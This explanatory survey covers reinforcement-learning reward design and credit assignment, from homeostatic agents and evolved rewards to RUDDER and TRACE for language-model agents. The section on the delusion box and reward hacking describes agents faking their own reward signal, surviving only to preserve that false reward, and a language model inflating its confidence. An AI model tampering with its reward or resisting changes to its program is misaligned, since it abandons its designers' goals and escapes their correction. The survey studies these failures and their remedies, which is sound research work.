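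Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) later simulated an agent's body over time in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. The agent needed two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2. After 6,000 steps it was only just reaching the first setpoint, and by 8,000 it was getting close to the second. By 14,000 it walked straight to the resource it needed. But while it was still exploring early on, its stores of both resources fell below zero. An animal would have died at that point, but the simulated agent carried on and learned from the experience.

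Yoshida and colleagues add in their 2025 review that the needs of a real body affect one another, so the best way to reach a setpoint may be to move away from it first. In their example, fever pushes temperature further from its ideal level but helps the body fight an infection, which can reduce the total deviation in the long run. The review also covers versions of the theory that learn from images, and one that researchers have run on a real robot. Its suggestions that money and social contact may also have setpoints are more speculative.

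### Machines with needs

In many artificial agents, a need changes only the reward. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot, Reachy, which learned made-up words for things that relieved its hunger and thirst. Running low on reserves did not make Reachy any less able to act, whereas an animal that goes without food grows weaker, which makes food harder to get.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) call an agent *vulnerable* if its ability to look after itself declines with its condition. In one of their three simulations, two agents collect food in an open field. The setpoint for energy is 0, each step uses 0.001, and a piece of food adds 0.1. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and the simulation ends if either agent falls below −1. Once an agent is stranded, its partner therefore has about 300 steps to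 bring it food. Accidents sometimes strand an agent that has been managing well.

The partner rescued the stranded agent only if half of that agent's drive counted towards its own. Without this coupling, observing the other agent's energy level made no difference, either here or in the two simpler simulations. Yoshida and Man showed that an agent will learn to relieve a need outside its own body if that need is part of its reward. They did not compare fragile bodies with sturdy ones, so their results don't show whether vulnerability itself improves learning.

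*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes a more thorough kind of vulnerability, in which low energy would blur an agent's sensors, weaken its movements and affect how it learns. *Interoceptive machine framework*, which proposes a penalty for leaving the preferred ranges, also reports no experiment. The agent receives this penalty at every step, so a long spell in poor condition adds up to a larger penalty than a short one, even without discounting. This avoids the weakness in Keramati and Gutkin's definition, but the designer still has to choose a weight for each variable.

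Needs can also shape behaviour without acting as rewards. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society whose members work and trade, the platform limits what agents can do by rejecting any action that would take an agent's energy, satiety or health below zero. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) describes an agent that measures its distance from a setpoint, much as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, but uses the result to adjust its learning. When a variable called stress is too high, the agent learns faster so that it can correct the mistakes causing the stress.

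Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested the idea that a reward for relieving needs is safe from abuse because an agent can never collect more relief than the drive it began with. In a small grid world, agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, they had three artificial needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up the key and opening the door. In one setting, all 20 agents with these needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 rewarded only for finishing. Agents learned no faster when their needs grew back than when the needs stayed relieved, so Metoyer attributes their speed to the rewards for the key and the door, which he had added by hand.

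Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero. They solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it, even though solving the task could still earn more reward than pressing the button alone. An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75, its starting drive, however often it pressed. The best solutions he found, which used the button once or twice on the way to the goal, earned at least 1.46 on every layout he checked. The agents kept their needs low but otherwise acted almost at random, so Metoyer describes the result as a failure to learn the task rather than a learned preference for the button. When he added a penalty of 0.1 for each press, all 20 agents solved the task again. With a penalty of 0.01, only three did.

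## What ties an internal reward to the agent's real good?

Most of the agents described so far learned from rewards that somebody had chosen for them. For example, Bozinovski filled in the CAA's first table, and Metoyer added the rewards for the key and the door. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a general way to judge such choices. The designer gives the same learner different rewards, runs it for a whole lifetime with each, and compares the lifetimes by a measure that the learner never receives.

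They call this measure *fitness*, after the reproductive success of animals, but it can be any rule that assigns a number to an agent's lifetime. For the post robot, fitness might be the number of letters it delivers in a year. The robot learns only from its battery gauge and any other signals its designer builds in. The designer counts the letters and uses the count to choose between designs, not to correct the robot.

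A *reward function* is the rule that fixes the reward for each situation. In the version of the theory that Singh and colleagues published in 2010, the best reward function for a learner A is

r* = argmax 𝔼[F(h)], over all r in R, with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here R is the set of reward functions that the learner's design allows, and P is the probability distribution over environments it might be born into. The learner enters an environment E and adapts to it using the reward function r, and h is the history of everything it observes and does. F(h) is the fitness of that life, 𝔼 is the average over environments and chance events, and "argmax" selects the r with the highest average fitness.

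During its life, the post robot learns where the charger is in its own building. The search for r* runs across many lives and many buildings, so r* can only reflect what holds in most of them, such as the fact that a robot with an empty battery can't deliver post.

One candidate in R, the *fitness-based* reward, rewards exactly what fitness measures, such as each letter delivered. Because R includes this reward, the best reward function in R must do at least as well. Experiments are needed to show whether it can do better.

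### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid. One corner always had food and another had water, and their positions changed only between lives. Each meal relieved the agent's hunger for one step and added a point to its fitness. Drinking added no points, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step. Since the corners were at least five steps apart, the agent had at most about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the food before it got thirsty again.

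The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation and corrects it after every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A fitness-based reward would have the same number in both columns. The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most, and there thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Agents with much larger penalties drank so often that they ate too little.

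With enough experience, Q-learning would learn that water leads to food even without a penalty. But value would first have to spread back from the food along the whole route to the water, as it did along the CAA's row of rooms. The penalty probably helps because it gives the agent feedback as soon as it drinks.

Adding a constant to every reward changes what an agent tries first, even though it doesn't change which policy is best in the long run. Agents that got a positive reward for eating and 0 for everything else did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because small negative rewards encourage exploration. The agent starts with estimates near zero, so an action that has earned −0.01 looks worse than one it hasn't tried.

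Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this exhaustive search with genetic programming, which creates new small programs by altering and combining the most successful ones. His evolved reward functions beat the best of the 3,240 reward functions using the same information about hunger and thirst. Adding irrelevant random numbers to the inputs slowed the search only a little, which suggests the method could handle larger problems, though he tested it only on this small one.

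Singh and colleagues used the same grid for an experiment on play. Two corners held boxes, and a closed box contained food. After opening a box, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did in that half could add to its fitness.

The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open. Agents therefore spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and they ate at a nearly steady rate as soon as food appeared. With the best fitness-based reward, every hungry step earned −0.01 whatever the agent did to the boxes, so the agent had to learn about them after the food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, which was harmful because they didn't stop to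 eat.

The 2010 article adds an experiment on exploration. A worm lies at the end of one of three dead-end corridors, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches it. The agent plans with a model learned from experience, but the model bases its predictions only on what the agent senses now, as if that were enough. It therefore predicts worms where the agent has found them before, and the agent can get stuck.

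Singh and colleagues combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, so it is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps. They averaged the results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
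|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer than one that moved at random. With the best reward function, taking an action untried for ten steps earned about six times as much reward as eating a worm. The small reward for eating still mattered, because without it an agent standing on a worm would have had little reason to eat it. Singh and colleagues chose the novelty measure because they expected exploration to help, so the search determined only how much to reward novelty.

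### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) explains when an agent's reward should differ from its designer's real goal. If the agent could always find the best policy for any reward, no reward would work better than the goal itself. A different reward helps only when the agent can't do this, because its life is short, it can't plan far enough ahead, or its picture of the world is wrong.

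Sorg tested this by returning to the three corridors and letting the agent see the worm. He varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, it needed to look eight steps ahead. Agents that could do so behaved optimally with a reward for eating alone, and agents that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever the reward. For agents in between, adding a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. When the worm was hidden again, the novelty reward made up for much of the agent's missing memory, but not all of it. Agents with the best reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 115 for an agent that kept track of which corridors it had searched.

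A short life can even reverse the right reward. In another of Sorg's worlds, the agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1.0 each. Fishing is harder to learn, because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward at different lengths of life:

| Length of life | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish |
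|---|---|---|
| Under about 12,000 steps (too short to learn fishing) | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 (too short for fishing to pay off) | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In the middle range, the agent did best for its designer when its own reward ranked worms above fish, even though the designer ranked fish above worms. With the designer's ranking, even after Sorg adjusted it by the best constant, agents took up fishing only when their lives lasted about 40,000 steps.

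Sorg also gave agents a penalty, which he compares to anxiety, for entering places where their predictions kept failing. One world had a dark room where the agent's location sensor couldn't tell two squares apart. Agents rewarded only for eating kept going in and out of the room and ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. Agents that also had the penalty and a small bonus for rarely tried actions walked around the room and ate about 90, almost as many as the best route outside it allowed. The same reward function, with no further tuning, also worked well in a world where a strong fan blew the agent off course.

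People may have rewards of this kind. Sorg cites the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who ask why people still fear a snake after learning it is harmless. They answer that people aren't good at telling snakes apart, and someone who guesses wrong may not live to learn from it, so evolution made people afraid of snakes in general.

A reward can therefore be wrong about a particular snake or fish and still lead to a better life, but its usefulness then depends on the learner's limits and surroundings. If an agent with the middle reward from Sorg's table lived for 50,000 steps, it would avoid fish when it should catch them.

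### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration a primary reward, like food. Psychologists once suspected that it was a secondary reward, which animals value only because exploring has led to food or comfort in the past. Singh and colleagues doubt this because children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. Exploration also keeps its appeal when primary rewards stop following it, whereas a secondary reward would lose its appeal.

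They argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are not sharply distinct. Both exist because they raised the fitness of learners across many environments, and they differ only in how directly the rewarded activity contributes to fitness. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play, but even sex is only a predictor of evolutionary success.

Their own experiments show how hard it is to separate extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. In 2009 they called the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, although both drinking and opening boxes contributed to fitness only by making eating possible. The continuum describes what rewards contribute to fitness, but rewards also differ in how an agent computes them. A novelty reward requires a record of what the agent has done, while a reward for food does not.

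### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In all these experiments, a researcher counted the food and picked the winning reward function. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed this step. Their simulated agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. An agent with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Reward functions spread through the population when they help agents survive and reproduce, so nobody has to calculate a fitness score.

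Each agent's reward is

w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (force of movement)

A child inherits the weights w₁ and w₂ from its single parent, with random changes. It doesn't inherit the parent's policy, so it must learn to behave from scratch. Both weights started near zero. After about ten million steps and 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving gets newborn agents to explore before they have found any food.

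Selection had less effect where food was plentiful. In a smaller space with the same food supply, agents lived about 19 times as long on average, and the weight for food stayed small. In another version, some of the food was poisonous, and eating it reduced an agent's energy by 0.4 or 0.6 units (the paper gives both figures). The weight for poison still became positive in most runs. Agents apparently survived despite this mistake because their reward for normal food was larger.

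In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) then added predators and let prey inherit rewards for being close to predators and to each other. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which works like fear. In the other two, most had a positive one, together with a strong reward for being near other prey. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesize that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary. When they gave predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, the prey evolved more fear.

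They also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that fell in. In all five runs that didn't end in extinction, agents evolved a positive reward for being near pitfalls. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, probably because agents ate less of it there. Some agents survived three or four falls, but many others died close by. A reward for approaching danger could survive because it also led agents to food. Births and deaths select for the combined effect of all an agent's rewards, so they don't guarantee that each signal rewards something good.

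Some predators with the largest mouths even evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept them from wiping out their prey. It is also possible that these predators caught enough prey by bumping into them, so selection on the reward for eating was weak.

### Working for an electric current

A reward that evolved in one range of environments may fail in another. In the 1950s, the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, he and Peter Milner then built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. In later experiments, animals pressed levers especially vigorously for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres. *Dopamine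 and Beyond* describes rats choosing such stimulation over food and water.

The rat's action triggers the current directly, so only the link from signal to benefit is missing. When rats evolved, P in Singh and colleagues' formula did not include environments with electrodes, so selection could not remove the weakness.

*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* cites older studies in which rats starved because they chose electrical brain stimulation over food, but it describes the idea that stimulation always overrides the need to eat as refuted. In its experiment, researchers stimulated rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, then stabilised and gained weight again. This shows that the current itself did them little harm, but they did not control it, so they never had to choose between it and food.

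McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, gave rats a choice between electrical brain stimulation at various frequencies and sugar pellets. The rats either clearly preferred sugar or had no preference. Stimulation can therefore compete with food, but rats don't always prefer it.

### An agent that rewrites its own senses

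In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a much more capable learner would do if it could control its own reward signal. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to change anything the world sends to its senses. The agents they considered are idealised learners that weigh every environment a computer program could describe. No real computer could run them, so the results come from argument, not simulation.

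An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show it the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it would earn honestly in a world with the box. Using the box earns more than p on average. Behaving honestly earns less than

p × r + (1 − p) × 1

even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If honest behaviour earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p exceeds two-thirds.

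Ring and Orseau argue that giving an agent an aim other than maximising reward doesn't necessarily help. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can fake them, and one that tries to predict its observations can feed itself a predictable stream. Both then stop perceiving the real world, whereas a reward-maximising agent can change its reward and leave its other senses alone.

They then supposed that the environment could alter the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it can keep its false reward only if its program stays intact. It may survive very well while no longer doing what its designer built it to do.

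### Reward hacking and its remedies

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. An agent can do this without tampering with its sensors, by finding behaviour that its designer didn't expect. Sorg gives the example of a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998. At first they gave it a small reward for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Eating too much rich food also fits this definition, as does a language model raising its confidence by agreeing with itself.

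Reward hacking requires a gap between reward and benefit, and an agent that can find it. This is a problem for Sorg's approach, because the rewards that help limited agents most can be far from the real goal. If an agent with perfect memory and foresight were given the reward that worked best in the worm experiment, it would get more reward from varying its movements than from catching worms. A designer who improves the learner may therefore need to change its reward too.

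For the bicycle's problem there is a remedy with a mathematical proof. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can safely add a bonus if it depends on the change in a score, Φ, attached to each situation. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is higher nearer the goal, riding towards it brings a bonus and riding away brings a penalty of about the same size. With γ at 1, the bonuses and penalties around a full circle add up to exactly zero. Bonuses of this form never change which policy is best, and designers have used them in many agents since. They can speed up learning. They can also help an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, because they favour plans that end in a situation with a high Φ. But Sorg found that for some limited agents, even the best bonus of this form helps less than other rewards. Such a bonus also does not stop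 an agent from tampering with the reward signal.

A designer can also penalise a known shortcut. As Metoyer's relief button showed, this requires choosing the right size of penalty as well as noticing the shortcut in advance. Singh and colleagues' framework suggests a more general approach of including environments with shortcuts in the search for a reward function. Reward functions that led agents to misuse the shortcuts would then score badly. But none of the searches described here included a way for agents to tamper with their reward, and a search that did would protect only against shortcuts similar to those in its environments.

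Ring and Orseau favour an agent that seeks knowledge. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and observations that it wrote itself rule out very few. They argue that it would therefore not use the delusion box consistently. They offer no experiment, and their remedy changes the agent's purpose. A knowledge-seeking post robot would have no reason to deliver letters once it had learned all it could from doing so.

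Another proposal keeps the original goal but changes how the agent judges success. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends an idea that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published in 2012. ("Wireheading", a name that recalls the electrode experiments, means tampering with one's own reward signal.) The agent builds a model of the world and rates the state of that modeled world instead of the signal it receives. A post robot of this kind would value a full battery rather than a gauge reading of 100. If it considered tampering with the gauge, its model would predict a higher reading but no change in the battery's charge, so it would see no gain.

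The argument is theoretical and depends on the agent's model being accurate. Hibbard gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves trying to dry their hair. He replies that an agent with such a poor model would have much simpler problems than wireheading. But a robot has to learn its model through its sensors. If its battery gauge has drifted and it has no other way to check its charge, it may wrongly conclude that an empty battery is full.

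## How is a late benefit traced back to the action that earned it?

Even a well-chosen reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. When the post robot docks at the end of a long route, its gauge jumps by 50 points, but the jump doesn't show which turns were needed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as learning from limited experience how much an action influences an outcome. The survey traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that a single success can depend on a vast number of decisions.

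The problem gets harder as more actions separate cause and effect. In a successful run of 5 actions, 31 combinations of actions (2⁵ − 1) might have produced the success, and in a run of 20, more than a million might have.

Chance events after an action also make its effect harder to detect. Suppose the right first turn adds 1 point to the robot's final charge, and every later step adds or removes 1 point at random. The random part of the total typically grows with the square root of the number of later steps, so the number of runs the robot needs to detect the first turn's effect grows in proportion to the number of later steps. With 100 later steps, it needs about 100 times as many runs as with one.

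### Learning from a change in prediction

An agent can start learning before the final outcome arrives. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is a 50 percent chance of rain on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday, the forecaster can immediately raise the prediction for days like Monday. Waiting for Saturday would mean remembering the whole week and then correcting every forecast at once. Sutton also points out that this learning needs no teacher, because the sequence of observations supplies the training examples.

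For the robot, let V(s) be its current estimate of the total reward to come if it goes forward from place s. When it moves from s to the next place s′ and receives a reward r, the *temporal-difference error* is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are what the robot now expects, given what has just happened, and the last is what it expected before. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected. The robot then adds αδ to V(s), where α is a step size between 0 and 1. Unlike the values in the CAA's table, these estimates stop growing once the predictions are right.

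Suppose the charger is five steps from the lobby. The robot always goes forward and earns 50 when it docks. We ignore the charge it uses on the way, so it earns nothing before that. Its estimates all start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 1.

On the first run, the robot's first four steps are between places it values at 0, so δ is 0 each time. On the fifth step, δ is 50, and the estimate for the fifth place rises to 25. On the second run, the fourth step leads to a place now valued at 25, so the estimate for the fourth place rises to 12.5. Credit moves back by one place per run, as it did in the CAA. The estimate for the first place stays at 0 for four runs and rises to only 1.6 on the fifth.

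In a corridor of 20 steps, the first step would get no credit until the twentieth run, and then less than a ten-thousandth of a point. On a real route with side exits, the robot would also have to find the charger again on each run, with nothing to guide its first few turns.

### A fading memory of recent actions

The robot can learn faster if it remembers what it has just done. An *eligibility trace* is a number attached to each action that shows how much credit the action can still receive. The idea goes back to Klopf, whose neurons adjusted the synapses that had recently made them fire. At every step, the robot reduces all its traces and then adds 1 to the trace of the action it has just taken:

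e ← γλe, then e ← e + 1 for the latest action

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the traces fade. The robot then changes the estimate for every action by αδe. With λ at 0, only the latest action has a trace, so the rule is the same as before. With λ at 0.8, when the robot docks, the traces are 1 for the fifth step, 0.8 for the fourth, 0.64 for the third, and so on.

| Step | One-step updates, after run 1 | One-step updates, after run 5 | Trace on docking | With the trace, after run 1 |
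|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.4 | 0.51 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 0.64 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 40.6 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 48.4 | 1 | 25 |

With the trace, the first step receives 10.2 points on the first run. The robot also doesn't need to store its whole route, because the traces summarise it.

### What a trace credits by mistake

A trace depends only on how recent an action is. Suppose that on its first run the robot stops at the third place, flashes its lamp, then continues to the charger. When the robot docks, the flash earns 12.8 points, while the second step, which it needed to reach the charger, earns only 10.2.

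More runs will correct the estimates but may not show the robot which actions helped. If the robot always docks after flashing its lamp, the estimate for flashing should be 50, the same as for going straight on. Both estimates are accurate, although the flash contributed nothing. Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers commonly use such values to stand for an action's influence, and that the field has no settled definition of credit. To find out that the flash was useless, the robot would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the flash, which a trace doesn't do.

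A long trace can also give earlier positions too much credit for a lucky result. Sutton describes a board-game player who knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90 percent of the time. The player reaches this position from a new one and happens to win. A method that learns only from final outcomes would rate the new position as winning, while one-step learning would rate it as bad because it leads to a position the player already knows is bad. Sutton proves that for simple predictors, setting λ to 1 has the same effect over a whole sequence as learning from the final outcome, so a very long trace can lead to the same error. However, one-step learning relies on estimates that may still be wrong early on.

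On long routes, no value of λ avoids both problems. With λ at 0.8, the first of 100 actions has almost no trace left by the end. With λ at 0.99, it keeps 37 percent of its trace, but a useless action halfway along keeps about 61 percent. In standard test problems, an intermediate λ usually works best, and performance often falls sharply as λ approaches 1. A trace that fades over a few steps also can't explain how an animal connects a food with an illness that begins hours later.

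### Moving the reward to an earlier step

Another approach is to move the reward. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a neural network with a memory to predict, at every step of a run, the run's total reward. They then reward the agent whenever this prediction changes instead of at the end, which they call *reward redistribution*.

Suppose the post robot needs a keycard to enter the charging room. It passes the card on step 3 of a 20-step run and picks it up in one run out of five. It earns 50 at the end if it has the card and nothing otherwise. A well-trained network predicts the average result, 10, before step 3. Taking the card raises the prediction to 50, so the robot gets +40 for that step. Leaving the card lowers the prediction to 0, so the robot gets −10. The first step gets the initial 10 whatever the robot does, and all the other steps get 0. The total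 is still 50 with the card and 0 without it. With an eligibility trace at λ = 0.8, picking up the card would receive only about 2 percent as much credit as the last step.

Because redistribution doesn't change the total reward for any run, it doesn't change which policies are best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this holds even for poor redistributions, as long as the agent gets a correction at the end for any error in the network's prediction. If the network predicted 46 points with the card, the robot would receive the missing 4 on docking.

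The bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe also depend on changes in a score. But a designer adds them to the original reward, so the agent still has to learn about the late reward. In the best case, RUDDER leaves no late reward to learn about, so the agent can compare actions by their average immediate reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested how long agents take to learn to give up an early reward for a larger late one. In a small grid world, only the first two moves of each run mattered. If the agent went up and then right, it lost 50 points at once but gained 150 at the end. After any other pair of moves, it gained 50 at once and nothing later. When the late reward arrived at step 20, RUDDER needed about 1,050 runs on average to reach 90 percent of the best score. Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000, and the best method that adds a bonus needed about 36,000.

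The comparison makes RUDDER look somewhat better than it is. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left out methods that average the totals of whole runs, though they acknowledge that such methods solve this task very fast. They also say that RUDDER's advantage grows exponentially with the delay. They prove that one-step learning can need exponentially many updates, but the measured times in this task grew more slowly. Q-learning took about 4 times as long when the delay doubled from 10 to 20 steps, as it would if its time grew with the square of the delay.

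Another of their tasks does include whole-run averaging as a comparison. In this task, the first action decides whether the agent gets a bonus at the end, but random events along the way add a lot of noise to the total. With a delay of 20 steps, averaging took about 22,900 runs and RUDDER about 3,800. With 50 steps, averaging took about 73,200 and RUDDER about 3,900. This is better evidence for redistribution, because the network can learn to assign the noise to the events that caused it instead of to the first action.

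Adding RUDDER to a standard learning method raised the final score in 29 of 52 Atari video games, lowered it in 21 and made no difference in two. The gains were large in some games with long delays. In *Bowling*, where points arrive only after the ball has hit the pins, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball, and the score rose from 56 to 192. But in *Hero* the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network's predictions, which led RUDDER to reward actions that had earned nothing. RUDDER also can't redistribute a reward that the agent never finds, and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must explore a long way before it scores, both versions scored zero.

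Researchers later tried simpler ways to divide up a late reward. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step of a run an equal share. This can help because an action that matters will appear more often in successful runs, so its average share will be higher. Other methods fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the total for the run.

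### One score for dozens of tool calls

Language models now face the same problem when they work as agents. *Self-Credit* (2026) formally defines a task in which an agent receives a question, then repeatedly reasons, takes an action and reads the result. Its actions might include running a search, opening a page or executing code. The agent gets an external reward of 1 or 0 only after its final answer, which may follow dozens of actions.

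A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses a single reward per attempt and compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, everything the model did in those two gets a credit of +1.73, and everything in the other six gets −0.58. A pointless search in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

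Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply the temporal-difference error to each tool call. (The name is an acronym, not a reference to eligibility traces.) They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. After every tool call, they give this copy the transcript so far and measure how probable it finds the correct answer. From the average log probability of the answer's tokens, ℓ, they compute a gap

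d = −ℓ + 0.1

which gets smaller as the correct answer becomes easier to predict. The credit for a call is the natural logarithm of the gap before it divided by the gap after it. This is a temporal-difference error with no immediate reward and γ at 1, where the value of a situation is the logarithm of the first gap divided by the current one. Halving the gap therefore earns the same credit whether the agent is far from the answer or close to it.

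Suppose an agent makes four calls, with these gaps:

| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that lists some links | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Open the right page | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Repeat the search | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open a misleading page | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |

The credits add up to 0.69, which is ln(4/2), where 4 is the first gap and 2 is the last. Repeating a search a hundred times would not change the total, so the agent can't earn extra credit by adding unnecessary steps.

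However, the first search gets no credit in this table, even though it found the link to the right page. To fix this, Tao and colleagues give each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The first search then gets 0.45. But this has the same drawback as a long eligibility trace. The repeated search did no harm, but it now gets −0.31 because the agent opened a misleading page afterwards. (These figures leave out a share of the final score that the method adds to the last few calls.)

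Tao and colleagues trained two models to answer questions that require many searches, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. They trained the models on made-up questions and tested them on others, including BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed collection of documents.

| Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus (%) | Smaller model (4 billion parameters) | Larger model (30 billion) |
|---|---|---|
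| Before training | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 |

Credit for each call clearly helped, but most of the improvement came from the final score alone. GRPO, which uses only the final score, accounted for about 23 of the 28 points the smaller model gained. Another such method reached 39.7 percent with the larger model, only about 3 points behind TRACE. Tao and colleagues ran most of their comparisons between settings only once, so small differences may be due to chance. But when they made each call share credit with too many later ones, the smaller model's accuracy dropped sharply to 28.9 percent, slightly below GRPO's.

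TRACE also needs the correct answer to every training question. The agent doesn't see the answer, but the training program uses it to score every call, in effect turning a single teacher's mark into dozens. An agent couldn't learn this way from a question that nobody has answered.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's own probabilities to help assign credit to each step. The method measures how unlikely each response was under the model, compared with the others in the same attempt, and uses this to set how much of a step's credit comes from the result of the whole attempt and how much from comparisons at that step. An unlikely response may mark a point where the model could easily have done something else. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, the method had the highest average success rate of those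 compared and needed almost no extra computation. The final reward still comes from outside the model, so the probabilities affect only how the method divides it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead revises the value of each step after the attempt is over.

Real tasks can be much longer than those in most of these experiments. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers had tested such methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while agents that fix software routinely take 50 to 100 or more. TRACE's limit of 60 calls falls within that range. The survey also notes that most methods assume a clear final reward, and that assigning credit when the reward is uncertain remains largely unsolved.

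### Learning the wrong route faster

All of these methods work out which actions to credit for a signal, but none can check whether the signal corresponds to a real benefit. Suppose a second dock, five steps down another corridor, is faulty and resets the robot's gauge to full without charging the battery. If the reading jumps by 50, one-step learning gives the first step towards the faulty dock 1.6 points after five visits, while an eligibility trace gives it 10.2 points after one. Better credit assignment therefore leads the robot to the faulty dock sooner.

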